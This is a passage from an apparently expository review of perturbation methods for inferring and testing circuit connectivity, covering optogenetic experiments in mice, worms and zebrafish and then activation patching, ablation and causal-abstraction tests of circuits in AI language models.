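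Stimulation can remove most of this freedom. In Tolle and colleagues' model, stimulating a latent variable cuts it off from the past, so its new value depends only on the stimulus and noise. If, for every two latent variables, some stimulus controls exactly one of them, the data determine the latent variables except for their order, scale and zero point. This condition is weaker than Hyttinen and colleagues', which also requires a stimulus that controls only the other variable. In Tolle and colleagues' model, the order of events can show the direction of influence.

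A connection in this model links two patterns of activity, not two neurons. Tolle and colleagues used 12 latent variables for recordings from 96 electrodes in a macaque's prefrontal cortex, and 25 for recordings from 99 contacts in a person with epilepsy. As with Langdon and Engel's latent circuits, many synaptic wirings could produce the same latent dynamics. The scale can also be negative, which would reverse the sign of a latent variable's connections with the others.

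The result is more useful for questions about mechanisms, such as whether a circuit has one stable state or two. Tolle and colleagues simulated a system with two stable states. As they increased the number of stimuli from none to about 600, the accuracy of the recovered latent variables rose from near chance to near its maximum. Varying the strength of the stimuli helped most, and irregular timing also helped. Both make the system visit more states, and the theorem covers only the states it visits.

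In these simulations, a model could reconstruct the recordings almost perfectly and still have the wrong latent variables. Its accuracy in predicting later activity from the initial state alone was a better guide to whether they were correct, and this can be checked even when the true latent variables are unknown. The nonlinear model made such predictions better than a linear one for the stimulated macaque and human recordings, but this does not show that its latent variables are correct. The method also assumes that stimulation fully overrides a latent variable's normal inputs. Real stimulation may not do so, although the method tolerated some departure from this assumption in simulations.

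### How strongly to stimulate

Stimulation also helps methods that infer weights from ongoing fluctuations instead of separate responses. Simeon tested this on simulated networks of 12 neurons whose activity came partly from internal rhythms. Some neurons also received independent random stimulation. Simeon varied the stimulation strength and the fraction of neurons recorded in each session, then measured the error as the overall distance between the true and inferred weight matrices, divided by the number of neurons. Chance-level error was about 0.54.

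When each session recorded 66% to 100% of the neurons, the error without stimulation was above 4.0, far worse than chance. Moderate stimulation, at a strength of about 0.5, reduced it to about 0.03. The error began to rise again above a strength of 2. When each session recorded only 33% of the neurons, the strength of stimulation made little difference.

Without stimulation, the internal rhythms produced too few independent patterns to determine all the weights. The calculation divides by the variance of each pattern, so when that variance is almost zero, tiny errors become enormous. A penalty on large weights could prevent such extreme values, but it could not supply the missing information. Random stimulation can supply it by adding new patterns.

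These results do not support a strength of 0.5 as a general recommendation, because the networks were small and Simeon describes independent stimulation of each neuron as the most favourable case.

### Nonlinearity, noise and plasticity

In a nonlinear network, responses to small stimuli depend on the slope of each neuron's response curve at its current input. *Application of modular response analysis to medium- to large-size biological systems* bases the method on a first-order approximation around a steady state. Suppose each neuron's activity is tanh of its total input. If the experimenter corrects for unknown stimulation strengths as before, the calculation returns each weight multiplied by the slope of the receiving neuron's curve. At a total input of 1, the slope of tanh is 0.42, so a weight of 0.5 appears as 0.21. A neuron that is silent because it is well below its threshold has a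 slope of zero and appears to receive no connections. The inferred weights can therefore change with the animal's state while the synapses stay the same.

Hyttinen and colleagues tested their linear method on data from a public competition, which came from simulated gene networks with realistic, nonlinear dynamics. Compared with the roughly 30 teams that had entered, it ranked between second and tenth in the five groups of networks. The method can therefore be useful even when its main assumption, linearity, is false, although the theorem no longer guarantees its answers. For one kind of nonlinear model, *Noisy-OR Models with Latent Confounding* (2012) proves that essentially the same pair condition identifies the weights. In this model, each variable is either on or off, and each active cause has its own chance of switching on its target.

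Small perturbations keep the linear approximation accurate, but noise can hide the responses to them. Thomaseth, Fey and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of measurement noise, experimental design, and estimation methods*, simulated two signalling pathways and found that large perturbations gave better results even when the responses were nonlinear. Realistic measurement noise produced many extreme errors in the inferred interactions, because inverting the table of responses involves dividing by a combination of measurements that noise sometimes pushes close to zero. Thomaseth and colleagues recommend averaging repeated measurements before inverting the table.

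Noise affects Simeon's method differently, by making its weight estimates too small. If the neurons vary independently with a variance of 1 and the measurement noise has a variance of 0.25, every estimate is 20% too small. A longer recording does not correct this, so an experimenter would have to measure the noise separately and subtract its variance.

Plasticity causes a different problem, because all these methods combine experiments as if the weights stayed the same throughout. Suppose that A drives B and B drives C, each with a weight of 0.5, and A has no synapse on C. Stimulating A raises B by 0.5 and C by 0.25. If the synapse from B to C strengthens to 0.6 before the experimenter stimulates B, C's response to B will be 0.6. The calculated effect of A on C through B is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is more than the measured 0.25, so the calculation gives a false inhibitory weight of −0.05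 from A to C. Stimulating the neurons in random order and repeating the first stimuli at the end of the session would help to reveal such changes.

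## Perturbation tests of models fitted to brain data

To calculate weights directly from responses, an experimenter has to stimulate nearly every neuron that matters. Most brain experiments silence a whole region or stimulate a few cells, which yields far fewer responses than there are weights. Those responses can still show that a fitted model is wrong if the researcher leaves them out of the fitting and then checks whether the model predicts them. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say in *State of Brain Emulation* that researchers should judge models by their responses to controlled perturbations as well as by their predictions of ordinary activity.

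### The procedure

A perturbation test has five steps:

1. Fit the model to unperturbed recordings, keeping some back to check the fit.
2. Fix all its weights.
3. Apply to the model the same perturbation that the animal received, in the same cells and at the same time, and note the predicted response.
4. Do the same with rival models. These should include one that contradicts the claim and a trivial rule, such as "the perturbation changes nothing".
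5. Compare all the predictions with the animal's response.

A perturbation cannot distinguish between models that all predict the same response to it. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which two brain areas, A and B, are both active on half of the trials and both silent on the rest. In the feedforward version, A receives an outside input on 50% of trials and always activates B. In the recurrent version, each area receives its own input on 29% of trials, and either area always activates the other. At least one input then arrives on 50% of trials, so the two versions produce identical data.

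Sourmpis and colleagues separate the versions by silencing B. The same rules also give the results of other perturbations:

| Perturbation | Feedforward version | Recurrent version |
|---|---|---|
| Force A on | B active on 100% of trials | B active on 100% of trials |
| Silence B | A active on 50% | A active on 29% |
| Force B on | A active on 50% | A active on 100% |

Forcing A on does not help distinguish the recurrent version from the alternative. Silencing B does, but it takes just over 30 trials on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. Forcing B on is much faster. A single trial in which A stays silent rules out the recurrent version, and five trials in a row with A active favour the recurrent version by 32 to 1.

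### Two circuits with nearly the same activity

Sourmpis and colleagues then built a realistic version of this problem. They simulated two reference circuits, each with 250 spiking neurons in area A and 250 in area B. Only one of the circuits had connections from B back to A. The researchers adjusted the circuits until every neuron had almost the same average activity in both. In each circuit, a stimulus activated both areas on about half of the trials, which the researchers called hits.

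The researchers fitted two kinds of network to 1,000 trials from each circuit and checked the fit on another 1,000. The standard network had smooth, non-spiking units, and any unit could excite or inhibit any other. The constrained network had spiking units and obeyed Dale's law, so each unit either excited or inhibited all its targets. Its inhibitory units could connect only within their own area, and the fitting procedure penalised connections between areas. Neither network received information about whether the circuit contained feedback.

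The researchers then perturbed area B by injecting current into its excitatory units to activate it, or into its inhibitory units to silence it. They measured how far each network's activity in area A was from the reference circuit's. They also removed the features of the constrained network one at a time. Lower numbers are better:

| Fitted network | Feedforward circuit, unperturbed | Feedforward circuit, perturbed | Recurrent circuit, unperturbed | Recurrent circuit, perturbed |
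|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Constrained | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Constrained, without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Constrained, with inhibition between areas | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Constrained, without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Constrained, without the penalty on connections between areas | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
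| Constrained, fitted only to trial averages | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The standard network fitted the unperturbed trials best but predicted the perturbed ones far worse than the constrained network did. When the researchers silenced B, every trial in the standard network became a hit. Silencing B in the recurrent reference circuit lowered the hit rate by 3 percentage points, and silencing it in the feedforward one had no effect. Averaged over both circuits and both kinds of perturbation, the error in the predicted change in hit rate was 48.5 percentage points for the standard network and 7 for the constrained one. The network in the last row of the table had the worst unperturbed fit, yet it predicted the perturbed trials much better than the standard network did.

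Dale's law and local inhibition made the most difference. To silence B, the light excites B's inhibitory neurons. If those neurons can connect to A in the model, they suppress A directly, which they cannot do in the reference circuit. Fitting to unperturbed activity does not remove these connections, because that activity contains little information about them. Spikes made no significant difference. The penalty on connections between areas did not produce a significant improvement either, because the results without it varied widely from one fit to the next.

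The comparison favoured the constrained network because the reference circuits also obeyed Dale's law and had only local inhibition. The result shows that correct constraints help, but not that these constraints are correct for a brain.

### Predicting behaviour in mice

To test on real data, Sourmpis and colleagues used recordings from 18 mice trained to lick a spout if they felt a touch on a whisker. The mice had to wait to lick until a tone sounded, one second after the touch. The researchers fitted networks of 1,500 units to the activity of neurons in six areas of the cortex and to jaw movements. In separate sessions, experimenters had silenced one area at a time during the touch, the delay or the response.

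The standard network again fitted the unperturbed trials better, with a distance of 0.62 against 0.76 for the constrained network. But it was worse at predicting how silencing changed the rate of licking, with an average error of 21 percentage points against 16. Dale's law and local inhibition again explained most of the improvement. The constrained network was accurate for three areas (the primary whisker sensory area, the anterior lateral motor area and the tongue and jaw motor area) and underestimated the effect of silencing the other three.

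This improvement is real but modest, and the test was only partly blind. The researchers did not use the perturbed trials to fit any weights, but they did choose the strength of simulated light that best reproduced the mice's licking. They had no neural recordings from the silenced sessions, so they could test only the predicted behaviour, and a network could predict the right amount of licking while being wrong about how the other areas responded.

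### What a passed test rules out

When a model passes a perturbation test, the result counts against only wirings that predict a different response. If two equally active neurons in B drive a neuron in A, silencing all of B reveals only the sum of their weights. An experimenter would have to silence one of the two neurons alone to distinguish weights of 2 and 3 from weights of 1 and 4, as in the earlier example.

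Silencing an area can therefore help to establish whether it influences another area, but not the strength of any single connection. Sourmpis and colleagues say that their method is not suitable for recovering individual synapses. Detecting feedback also depends on what the experimenter measures. The hit rate alone could not have shown which of the two reference circuits had feedback, because silencing B changed it by 0 points in one and 3 points in the other, a difference smaller than the constrained network's average error of 7 points.

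The researchers therefore looked for a more specific sign, an early rise in A's activity on perturbed trials, which occurs only if B drives A directly. The constrained networks reproduced this difference between the circuits, but here the spikes and the penalty on connections between areas also seemed to matter. Sourmpis and colleagues call these results subtle and expect them to be less reproducible than the main finding. Their evidence that models of this type better predict the effects of silencing is therefore much stronger than their evidence that this fitted model has the right feedback.

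### Stimulating single cells in the visual cortex

Single-cell stimulation allows more specific tests. In *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, Chettih and Harvey (2019) introduced influence mapping, which uses a focused laser to make one neuron fire and calcium imaging to measure the effect on neighbouring neurons. They used it in the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake mice watching visual stimuli. On average, stimulating an excitatory neuron suppressed its neighbours.

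The anatomy alone might have suggested the opposite. *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks* (2021) explains that excitatory neurons in this layer connect more often and more strongly if they respond to similar stimuli. This had led to the hypothesis that such neurons amplify one another's activity. But they may also excite the same inhibitory neurons. Suppose that excitatory neuron E1 drives excitatory neuron E2 with a weight of 0.2, E1 drives an inhibitory neuron with a weight of 0.8, and the inhibitory neuron drives E2 with a weight of −0.5. Raising E1 by 1 changes E2 by

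0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2.

The paper simulated Chettih and Harvey's experiment in a network whose excitatory and inhibitory connections had both changed through learning. Stimulating one excitatory neuron suppressed others with similar preferences. The experiment therefore counts against models in which similar neurons only amplify one another. The experiment does not determine the weights, because E2 would also fall by 0.2 if E1 had no synapse onto E2 and the inhibitory route were half as strong. In *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, Sadeh and Clopath (2020) instead varied the connectivity of simulated networks to find out how it shapes a single neuron's influence, and used the results to interpret experiments that seemed to contradict one another.

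*Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025) addresses the same conflict with a much larger experiment. The researchers suspected that one circuit could strengthen or suppress the pattern it received, depending on the input. They stimulated more than 1,000 groups of neurons with similar preferences in 15 mice, without any visual stimulus, and recorded about 1,400 neurons at a time. Stimulating small and large groups had opposite effects.

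That result rules out linear networks, whatever their weights, even those that predict every single-cell response correctly. In a linear network, the response to a group of neurons is the sum of the responses to its members. If each neuron on average suppresses its neighbours slightly, ten neurons together suppress them ten times as much, and the effect can never change sign as the group grows.

A model that passes a perturbation test in one brain area may not apply to another. *Local Differences in Network Organization in the Auditory and Parietal Cortex* (2025) used influence mapping to compare the two areas in the same ten mice and found that their local networks differed. The researchers targeted about 30 excitatory neurons in a typical session, so each map covers a small sample of the possible sources of influence.

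### A worm model compared with measured responses

*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (Morrison and Young, 2025) models 15 neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. The connectome determined which neurons could connect. The researchers estimated the signs and strengths of the synapses by linear regression on 22 recordings of whole-brain activity. For input from another 112 neurons, the model replayed their recorded activity instead of simulating them.

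The model switched irregularly between forward and backward states, much as real worms do, and reproduced the correlations between neurons. When Morrison and Young deleted the AIB neurons from the model, the average forward run lengthened from 0.30 to 0.38 minutes, which agreed with one experiment on worms. However, the model did not reproduce another experiment, in which worms without these neurons reversed less often.

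For a more detailed test, Morrison and Young stimulated each of the 15 neurons in the model and compared the responses with Randi and colleagues' signal propagation atlas. The two maps had some similarities, but neurons that promote the same direction of movement excited one another more strongly and more uniformly in the model than in the worm. Forward neurons also consistently inhibited backward neurons in the model, whereas in the worm they excited some and inhibited others.

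Morrison and Young suggest that the real neurons also influence one another through neurons outside the group of 15. Their model cannot represent these routes, because the replayed neurons do not respond when a modelled neuron changes. They also say that a response can differ in sign from the synapse because of gap junctions, the neurons' own dynamics and signals outside synapses. Some of the mismatch may come from the comparison itself, since the simulated responses were steady levels during continuous stimulation with no other input, while the atlas used pulses of half a second or less in worms with ongoing brain activity.

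### Several neurons stimulated at once

Ordinary optogenetic light spreads through tissue and activates many neurons together. *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues, 2023) shows how this makes unconnected neurons appear connected. In its example, light reaches neurons A and B, but only B drives neuron C. A fires just before C on many trials, so the standard analysis, which counts how often one neuron fires shortly after another, falsely detects a connection from A to C.

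This matters less for a perturbation test than for inferring connections, because the researcher can stimulate the same group of neurons in the model. The test is then fair but less specific, since a model that attributes neuron A's influence to neuron B, or the reverse, may still pass.

Focusing the light on one neuron avoids the problem, but that is difficult and yields data on few cells. Lepperød and colleagues propose a statistical remedy, based on the fact that a neuron cannot fire again for a short time after each spike. If A happens to be in this refractory period when the light arrives, A misses the pulse while B still responds. Exact spike times are hard to predict, so A misses pulses almost at random. Economists call such a source of variation an instrumental variable. The estimated influence of A on C is

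(C's firing when A is ready − C's firing when A is refractory) / (A's firing when A is ready − A's firing when A is refractory),

where "firing" means the probability of a spike after the pulse.

Suppose C fires after 25% of pulses whether or not A is refractory. The numerator is then zero, so A has no influence on C. Now suppose C fires after 26% of pulses when B is ready and 10% when B is refractory, and B fires after 80% of pulses when ready and never when refractory. The estimate for B is 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2, so each extra spike in B raises C's probability of firing by 0.2.

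The estimate is wrong if A's refractoriness depends on the state of the network. In a busy network, A is more likely to have just fired and C is more likely to fire anyway. C might then fire after 30% of pulses when A is refractory and 25% when A is ready, which makes it look as if A inhibits C. To correct for this, Lepperød and colleagues subtract C's activity before the pulse, a method called difference in differences. If C was already firing at 15% when A was refractory and 10% when A was ready, the pulse added 15 points in both cases, and the apparent inhibition disappears.

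In simulated networks, the combined method made smaller errors than the usual ones. Lepperød and colleagues used simulations because they knew of no recordings in which the true connections were known. The method also assumes that A's earlier spike affects C's response to the pulse only by making A refractory.

*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) uses the stimulation itself as the instrumental variable. In its simulations of a whole fly brain, ordinary regression gave biased estimates, while the instrumental-variable method converged on the true connections. Convergence was very slow because each neuron could affect so many others. With the connectome as a starting assumption, the method needed far less data where the connectome was right, and its estimates would still converge with enough data if the connectome was wrong.

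### Indirect routes and side effects

A model can also pass a perturbation test when it replaces a route through unrecorded neurons with a direct connection that doesn't exist. Lepperød and colleagues' method does not rule this out. They define influence as the total effect of one extra spike by all routes, and they say that how to isolate the direct part is unresolved. Researchers can include more of the circuit in the model, record with enough time resolution to see which neurons respond first, or claim only net influence.

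Silencing an area also disturbs the areas connected to it, so a change in behaviour may not come from the silenced neurons alone. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, Andrei and colleagues (2021) studied this in monkeys that had to detect faint visual patterns. They suppressed excitatory neurons in V1 on a random half of the trials while recording nearby activity with electrodes. Such recordings make a perturbation test much stricter, because the model must predict the activity of neighbouring neurons as well as the animal's behaviour.

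### Activity outside the natural range

Light can drive neurons into patterns that never occur naturally, such as all the inhibitory cells of an area firing at once. A model fitted to natural activity may then fail even if its wiring is right. Suppose a model has the correct connection weights but treats a neuron's response as linear, when the true response is the tanh of its input. At an input of 0.2, the model predicts 0.2, close to the true response of 0.197, but at an input of 2 it predicts 2 when the true response is 0.96.

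Experimenters can address this by stimulating at several strengths, starting with weak ones, and checking whether the evoked activity resembles natural activity. If the model predicts the responses to weak stimuli and fails only for strong ones, the error is more likely to be in its response curve than in its wiring. In the 2025 study of stimulated groups in V1, the researchers tried to recreate patterns like those that visual stimuli produce, so the results are more relevant to normal vision.

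If noise hides the response to a weak stimulus, a model that wrongly predicts no effect will still pass the test. Researchers should therefore report the smallest effect they could have detected.

### Compensation

Circuits can adjust to a perturbation. If a neuron dies or a gene is missing from birth, other connections may change until behaviour looks nearly normal. A researcher who deletes the same neuron from a fitted model sees only the immediate effect, so a mismatch may reflect compensation in the animal instead of an error in the model. This makes both matches and mismatches uncertain evidence in Morrison and Young's comparisons with worms that had lost neurons.

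Brief, reversible silencing leaves less time for such changes. Andrei and colleagues mixed perturbed and unperturbed trials at random, which prevents slow changes during the session from being mistaken for effects of the light. If the effect shrinks from the first perturbed trials to the last, the circuit or the animal's strategy may be adapting, and the earliest trials are the best test of the original wiring.

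Backup routes can hide the effect of a perturbation even without any adaptation. If either A or B is enough to activate C, silencing only one of them doesn't change C's activity. A model in which neither drives C would therefore correctly predict the result of silencing A alone or B alone. Silencing both together distinguishes that model from one in which either can activate C.

### Choosing the next target

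Testing every combination of neurons quickly becomes impractical. Five neurons form 31 possible groups, and 50 form about 10^15. Each stimulation also takes time and heats the tissue. *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps* (Morra, Fouke and colleagues, 2026) reviews several shortcuts. In compressed sensing, researchers stimulate groups of neurons and infer the individual connections by assuming that few exist. Group testing also pools neurons, but determines only whether each connection exists. Low-rank methods assume that a few patterns account for all the responses.

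Morra and colleagues' own method, OPhELIA, chooses each target in light of the results so far. For every pair of neurons it estimates θ, the probability that the second responds when the experimenter stimulates the first. After s responses in n trials, the estimate is (1 + s) / (2 + n). Each pair then gets a score,

(1 − 2 |estimate − 0.5|) × variance,

where the variance measures the remaining uncertainty about θ. The method adds up the scores over all the responding neurons and stimulates the target with the highest total.

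Two responses in four trials give an estimate of 0.5 and a score of 0.036. No responses in four trials give an estimate of 0.17 and a score of 0.007, because the answer is already fairly clear. Twenty responses in 40 trials also give an estimate of 0.5, but the score is 0.006 because further trials would add little. The full method also uses activity recorded before the experiment to predict which targets will be informative.

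Morra and colleagues tested it on larval zebrafish. In each of three fish, they stimulated 21 groups drawn from five targets, with 12 trials per group, and recorded 500 responding neurons. Even with only 5% of the trials, or about 13 stimulations per fish, a version combined with compressed sensing came closest of the four methods to the map from all the trials. This comparison doesn't show that 13 stimulations are enough for an accurate map. The researchers collected all the data beforehand and replayed it, so the method has not yet been used to choose targets during a live experiment. It assumes that each stimulation succeeds, and it records only whether a neuron responded, not the size or timing of its response.

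OPhELIA aims for a complete map, but a researcher who wants to test a claim needs only the perturbations on which rival models disagree. Fitted models can help to find these. Sourmpis and colleagues calculate how much a small current into each neuron would change the model's jaw movement, using the approximation

change in movement ≈ sum over neurons of (sensitivity to neuron i × current into neuron i).

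For each moment in a trial, they picked the 20 neurons with the highest or lowest sensitivities. In simulations with the fitted model, stimulating the high-sensitivity neurons increased the movement and stimulating the low-sensitivity ones reduced it. They did not test this in a mouse. An experimenter could run the same calculation on two rival models to find neurons whose stimulation increases movement in one and reduces it in the other, then stimulate those neurons in the animal.

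When researchers use the results of a perturbation to choose between models or adjust one, those results become part of the fit. Sourmpis and colleagues used perturbation results to compare constraints, so a model built on their findings needs to predict the results of perturbations that they did not use. An experimenter who selects targets adaptively can set some aside at the start and stimulate them only once the model is final.

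## Testing claimed circuits inside AI models

A researcher can perturb an AI model much more precisely than a brain, because software can change one unit directly without touching its neighbours. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour, use such perturbations to test claimed circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes recent arguments that the field should produce falsifiable and reproducible claims. Full access to the model makes claims easier to falsify and reproduce, but several incompatible circuits can still pass the same test.

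### Why readable weights are not enough

Knowing every weight in a network does not settle which weights produce a behaviour or what a unit's activity represents. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) illustrates this with a task called hierarchical equality, which is to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. The paper first builds a network by hand to follow this algorithm, then considers a network trained on the task, whose weights do not show whether it uses the algorithm. Training tends to spread each intermediate result over many units and to involve each unit in several results.

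Language models are harder still. Most are transformers, which contain attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which are small feedforward networks. Each component reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it, so a component can influence almost any later one. Even GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 144 attention heads.

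### Ablation, patching and interchange interventions

In an ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activity to zero, and measures how the output changes. Activation patching instead replaces the component's activity with the activity it had on another input. Suppose a model reads "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom handed the ball to" and correctly continues with "Anna". Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe patching as three runs:

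1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the activity of every component.
2. Run it on a changed prompt, here one in which Anna hands over the ball and the answer is "Tom".
3. Run one of the prompts again, but give one component the activity it had on the other.

A component is sufficient if its activity from the original prompt restores the answer "Anna" on the changed prompt. It is necessary if its activity from the changed prompt removes the answer "Anna" on the original prompt. A component can pass one test and fail the other. In the earlier example, where either a or b alone can switch on a unit, a is sufficient but not necessary.

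Researchers can test whether a whole circuit is sufficient and necessary for a behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else, and necessary if the behaviour fails when they ablate the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both.

A common measure of sufficiency is the faithfulness score, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define as

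faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m measures how strongly the output favours the right answer over the wrong one. G is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If m is 5 for G, 3.8 for C and −1 for ∅, the faithfulness is 4.8/6 = 0.8. The score does not measure whether the circuit is needed, and a "circuit" containing the entire model would score 1.

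An interchange intervention is a patch that tests a proposed algorithm. Take XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both", then outputs 1 if both values are 1. Suppose a researcher believes a certain unit holds the value of "A or B". They run the network on the inputs (0, 0) but give that unit the activity it had on (1, 1). In the algorithm, "A or B" changes to 1 while "not both" remains 1, so the output should be 1. XOR is 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so an output of 1 would be good evidence for the algorithm.

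Another algorithm computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either is true. Copying either of these values from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) doesn't change the output, because both values are 0 for both inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

### Searching every circuit in a small network

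Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's criteria single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check exhaustively. The first had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways.

The circuit-first search ran every possible subnetwork with all other units and connections removed, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. The next step was to try to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a unit's activity is 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). If activity above 0.2 counts as 1, the unit computes "A or B". With a threshold of 0.45 it copies A, and with a threshold of 0.7 it computes "A and B". An interpretation passed if the gates chosen for all the units were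 consistent with one another.

In the algorithm-first search, the researchers began with a formula for XOR and looked for units that could hold its intermediate values. They accepted a match only if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each. For the algorithm-first search, the researchers tried two formulas by hand, and both fitted, in a total of 159 different ways. In another XOR network of the same size, they found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and four of 56 possible formulas fitted.

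Some of these explanations differ only slightly, since the count treats circuits that differ by one connection as separate. Two of the four formulas that fitted, "not both, and A or B" and "neither both nor none", can use the same two units with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. The circuit-first search also missed every interpretation in which several units together represent one gate. The exact totals therefore mean little, but the search shows that perfect scores on these criteria don't determine which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it runs.

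Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches in networks with different sizes and training:

- *Size.* As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one algorithm-first match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the researchers tested only circuits that excluded more than 30% of the network.
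- *Number of tasks.* Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had fewer spare units. The decline was significant up to four gates but not beyond.
- *Noise.* Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of perfect circuits but increased the number of interpretations. It had no significant effect on the algorithm-first search.

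The researchers also varied how long they trained the networks, since a network that computes XOR imperfectly might allow more explanations. They concluded that more training could reduce the number of explanations but was unlikely to solve the problem.

Larger networks are impossible to search completely. Méloux and colleagues trained one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these. The researchers acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why. Choosing the smallest circuit did not leave a single explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

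### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

Matching each intermediate value to its own units is often too strict, because a network can mix values together. Suppose an algorithm's intermediate values are p and q, and the network holds p + q in unit 1 and p − q in unit 2. Neither unit holds p by itself, but half the sum of their activities equals p. If p = 1 and q = 2, the activities are 3 and −1. To change p to 5, a researcher converts the activities into p and q, replaces p, and converts back, which gives 7 and 3. The conversion is called an alignment map, and this one is linear, like the table T that earlier turned one linear network into another.

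Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the method becomes trivial if the map can be any reversible function. Every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
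- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

An unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activity, so the map can encode which inputs went into a swap. When it converts back to network activity, it can produce any pattern that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. The alignment is then perfect because of the map, and is no evidence of how the network normally computes.

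Sutter and colleagues' experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. With a nonlinear map, models with random, untrained weights reached 100% accuracy. In a small network for hierarchical equality, linear maps found the comparisons much less well in the third layer than in earlier layers. Nonlinear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer, so a claim about *where* the network makes its comparisons also depends on the kind of map.

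One response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only after full training, roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify the restriction formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that a rotation, a simple linear map, was enough to find the expected algorithm in a network trained on hierarchical equality. It also cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form, which a linear map would miss.

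That paper accepts the theorem and agrees that a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it. But it denies that every such algorithm *explains* the network's behaviour. A good explanation should predict what happens with new inputs. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing the pairs, the child should also manage shapes and arrows, provided they can tell one arrow from another. A map that works like a lookup table gives no reason to expect this.

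Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply. Their nonlinear maps worked on new examples of the same kind, but failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Ordinary held-out data are therefore too easy a test, and an alignment deserves more trust if it still works when the content changes in ways that should not matter to the algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues describe critics who argued that these interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. The method's defenders replied that its explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the model. That weaker standard is reasonable for controlling a model, but meeting it does not show which components normally produce the behaviour.

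### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Two circuits with different connections may still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model must predict D. They drew the tokens (words or parts of words) from four bands, ranging from rare to common in the model's training data, and added a control condition that sampled tokens by frequency. They found circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that repeatedly removes the connections with the least effect on the output. They ran it three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

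The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections that ACDC had selected for only one band generally helped with the others too. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also showed that the models could use internal activity from one band in place of activity from another. The differences in connections therefore don't establish that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways.

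Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that some connections are redundant, and small differences in the input determine which of them ACDC keeps.

This was visible only when the test kept just the connections that ACDC had selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component that sends at least one selected connection. If a head sends its output to 50 components and the circuit contains one of those connections, the looser test keeps all 50. It raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid that different sets of connections did the same job.

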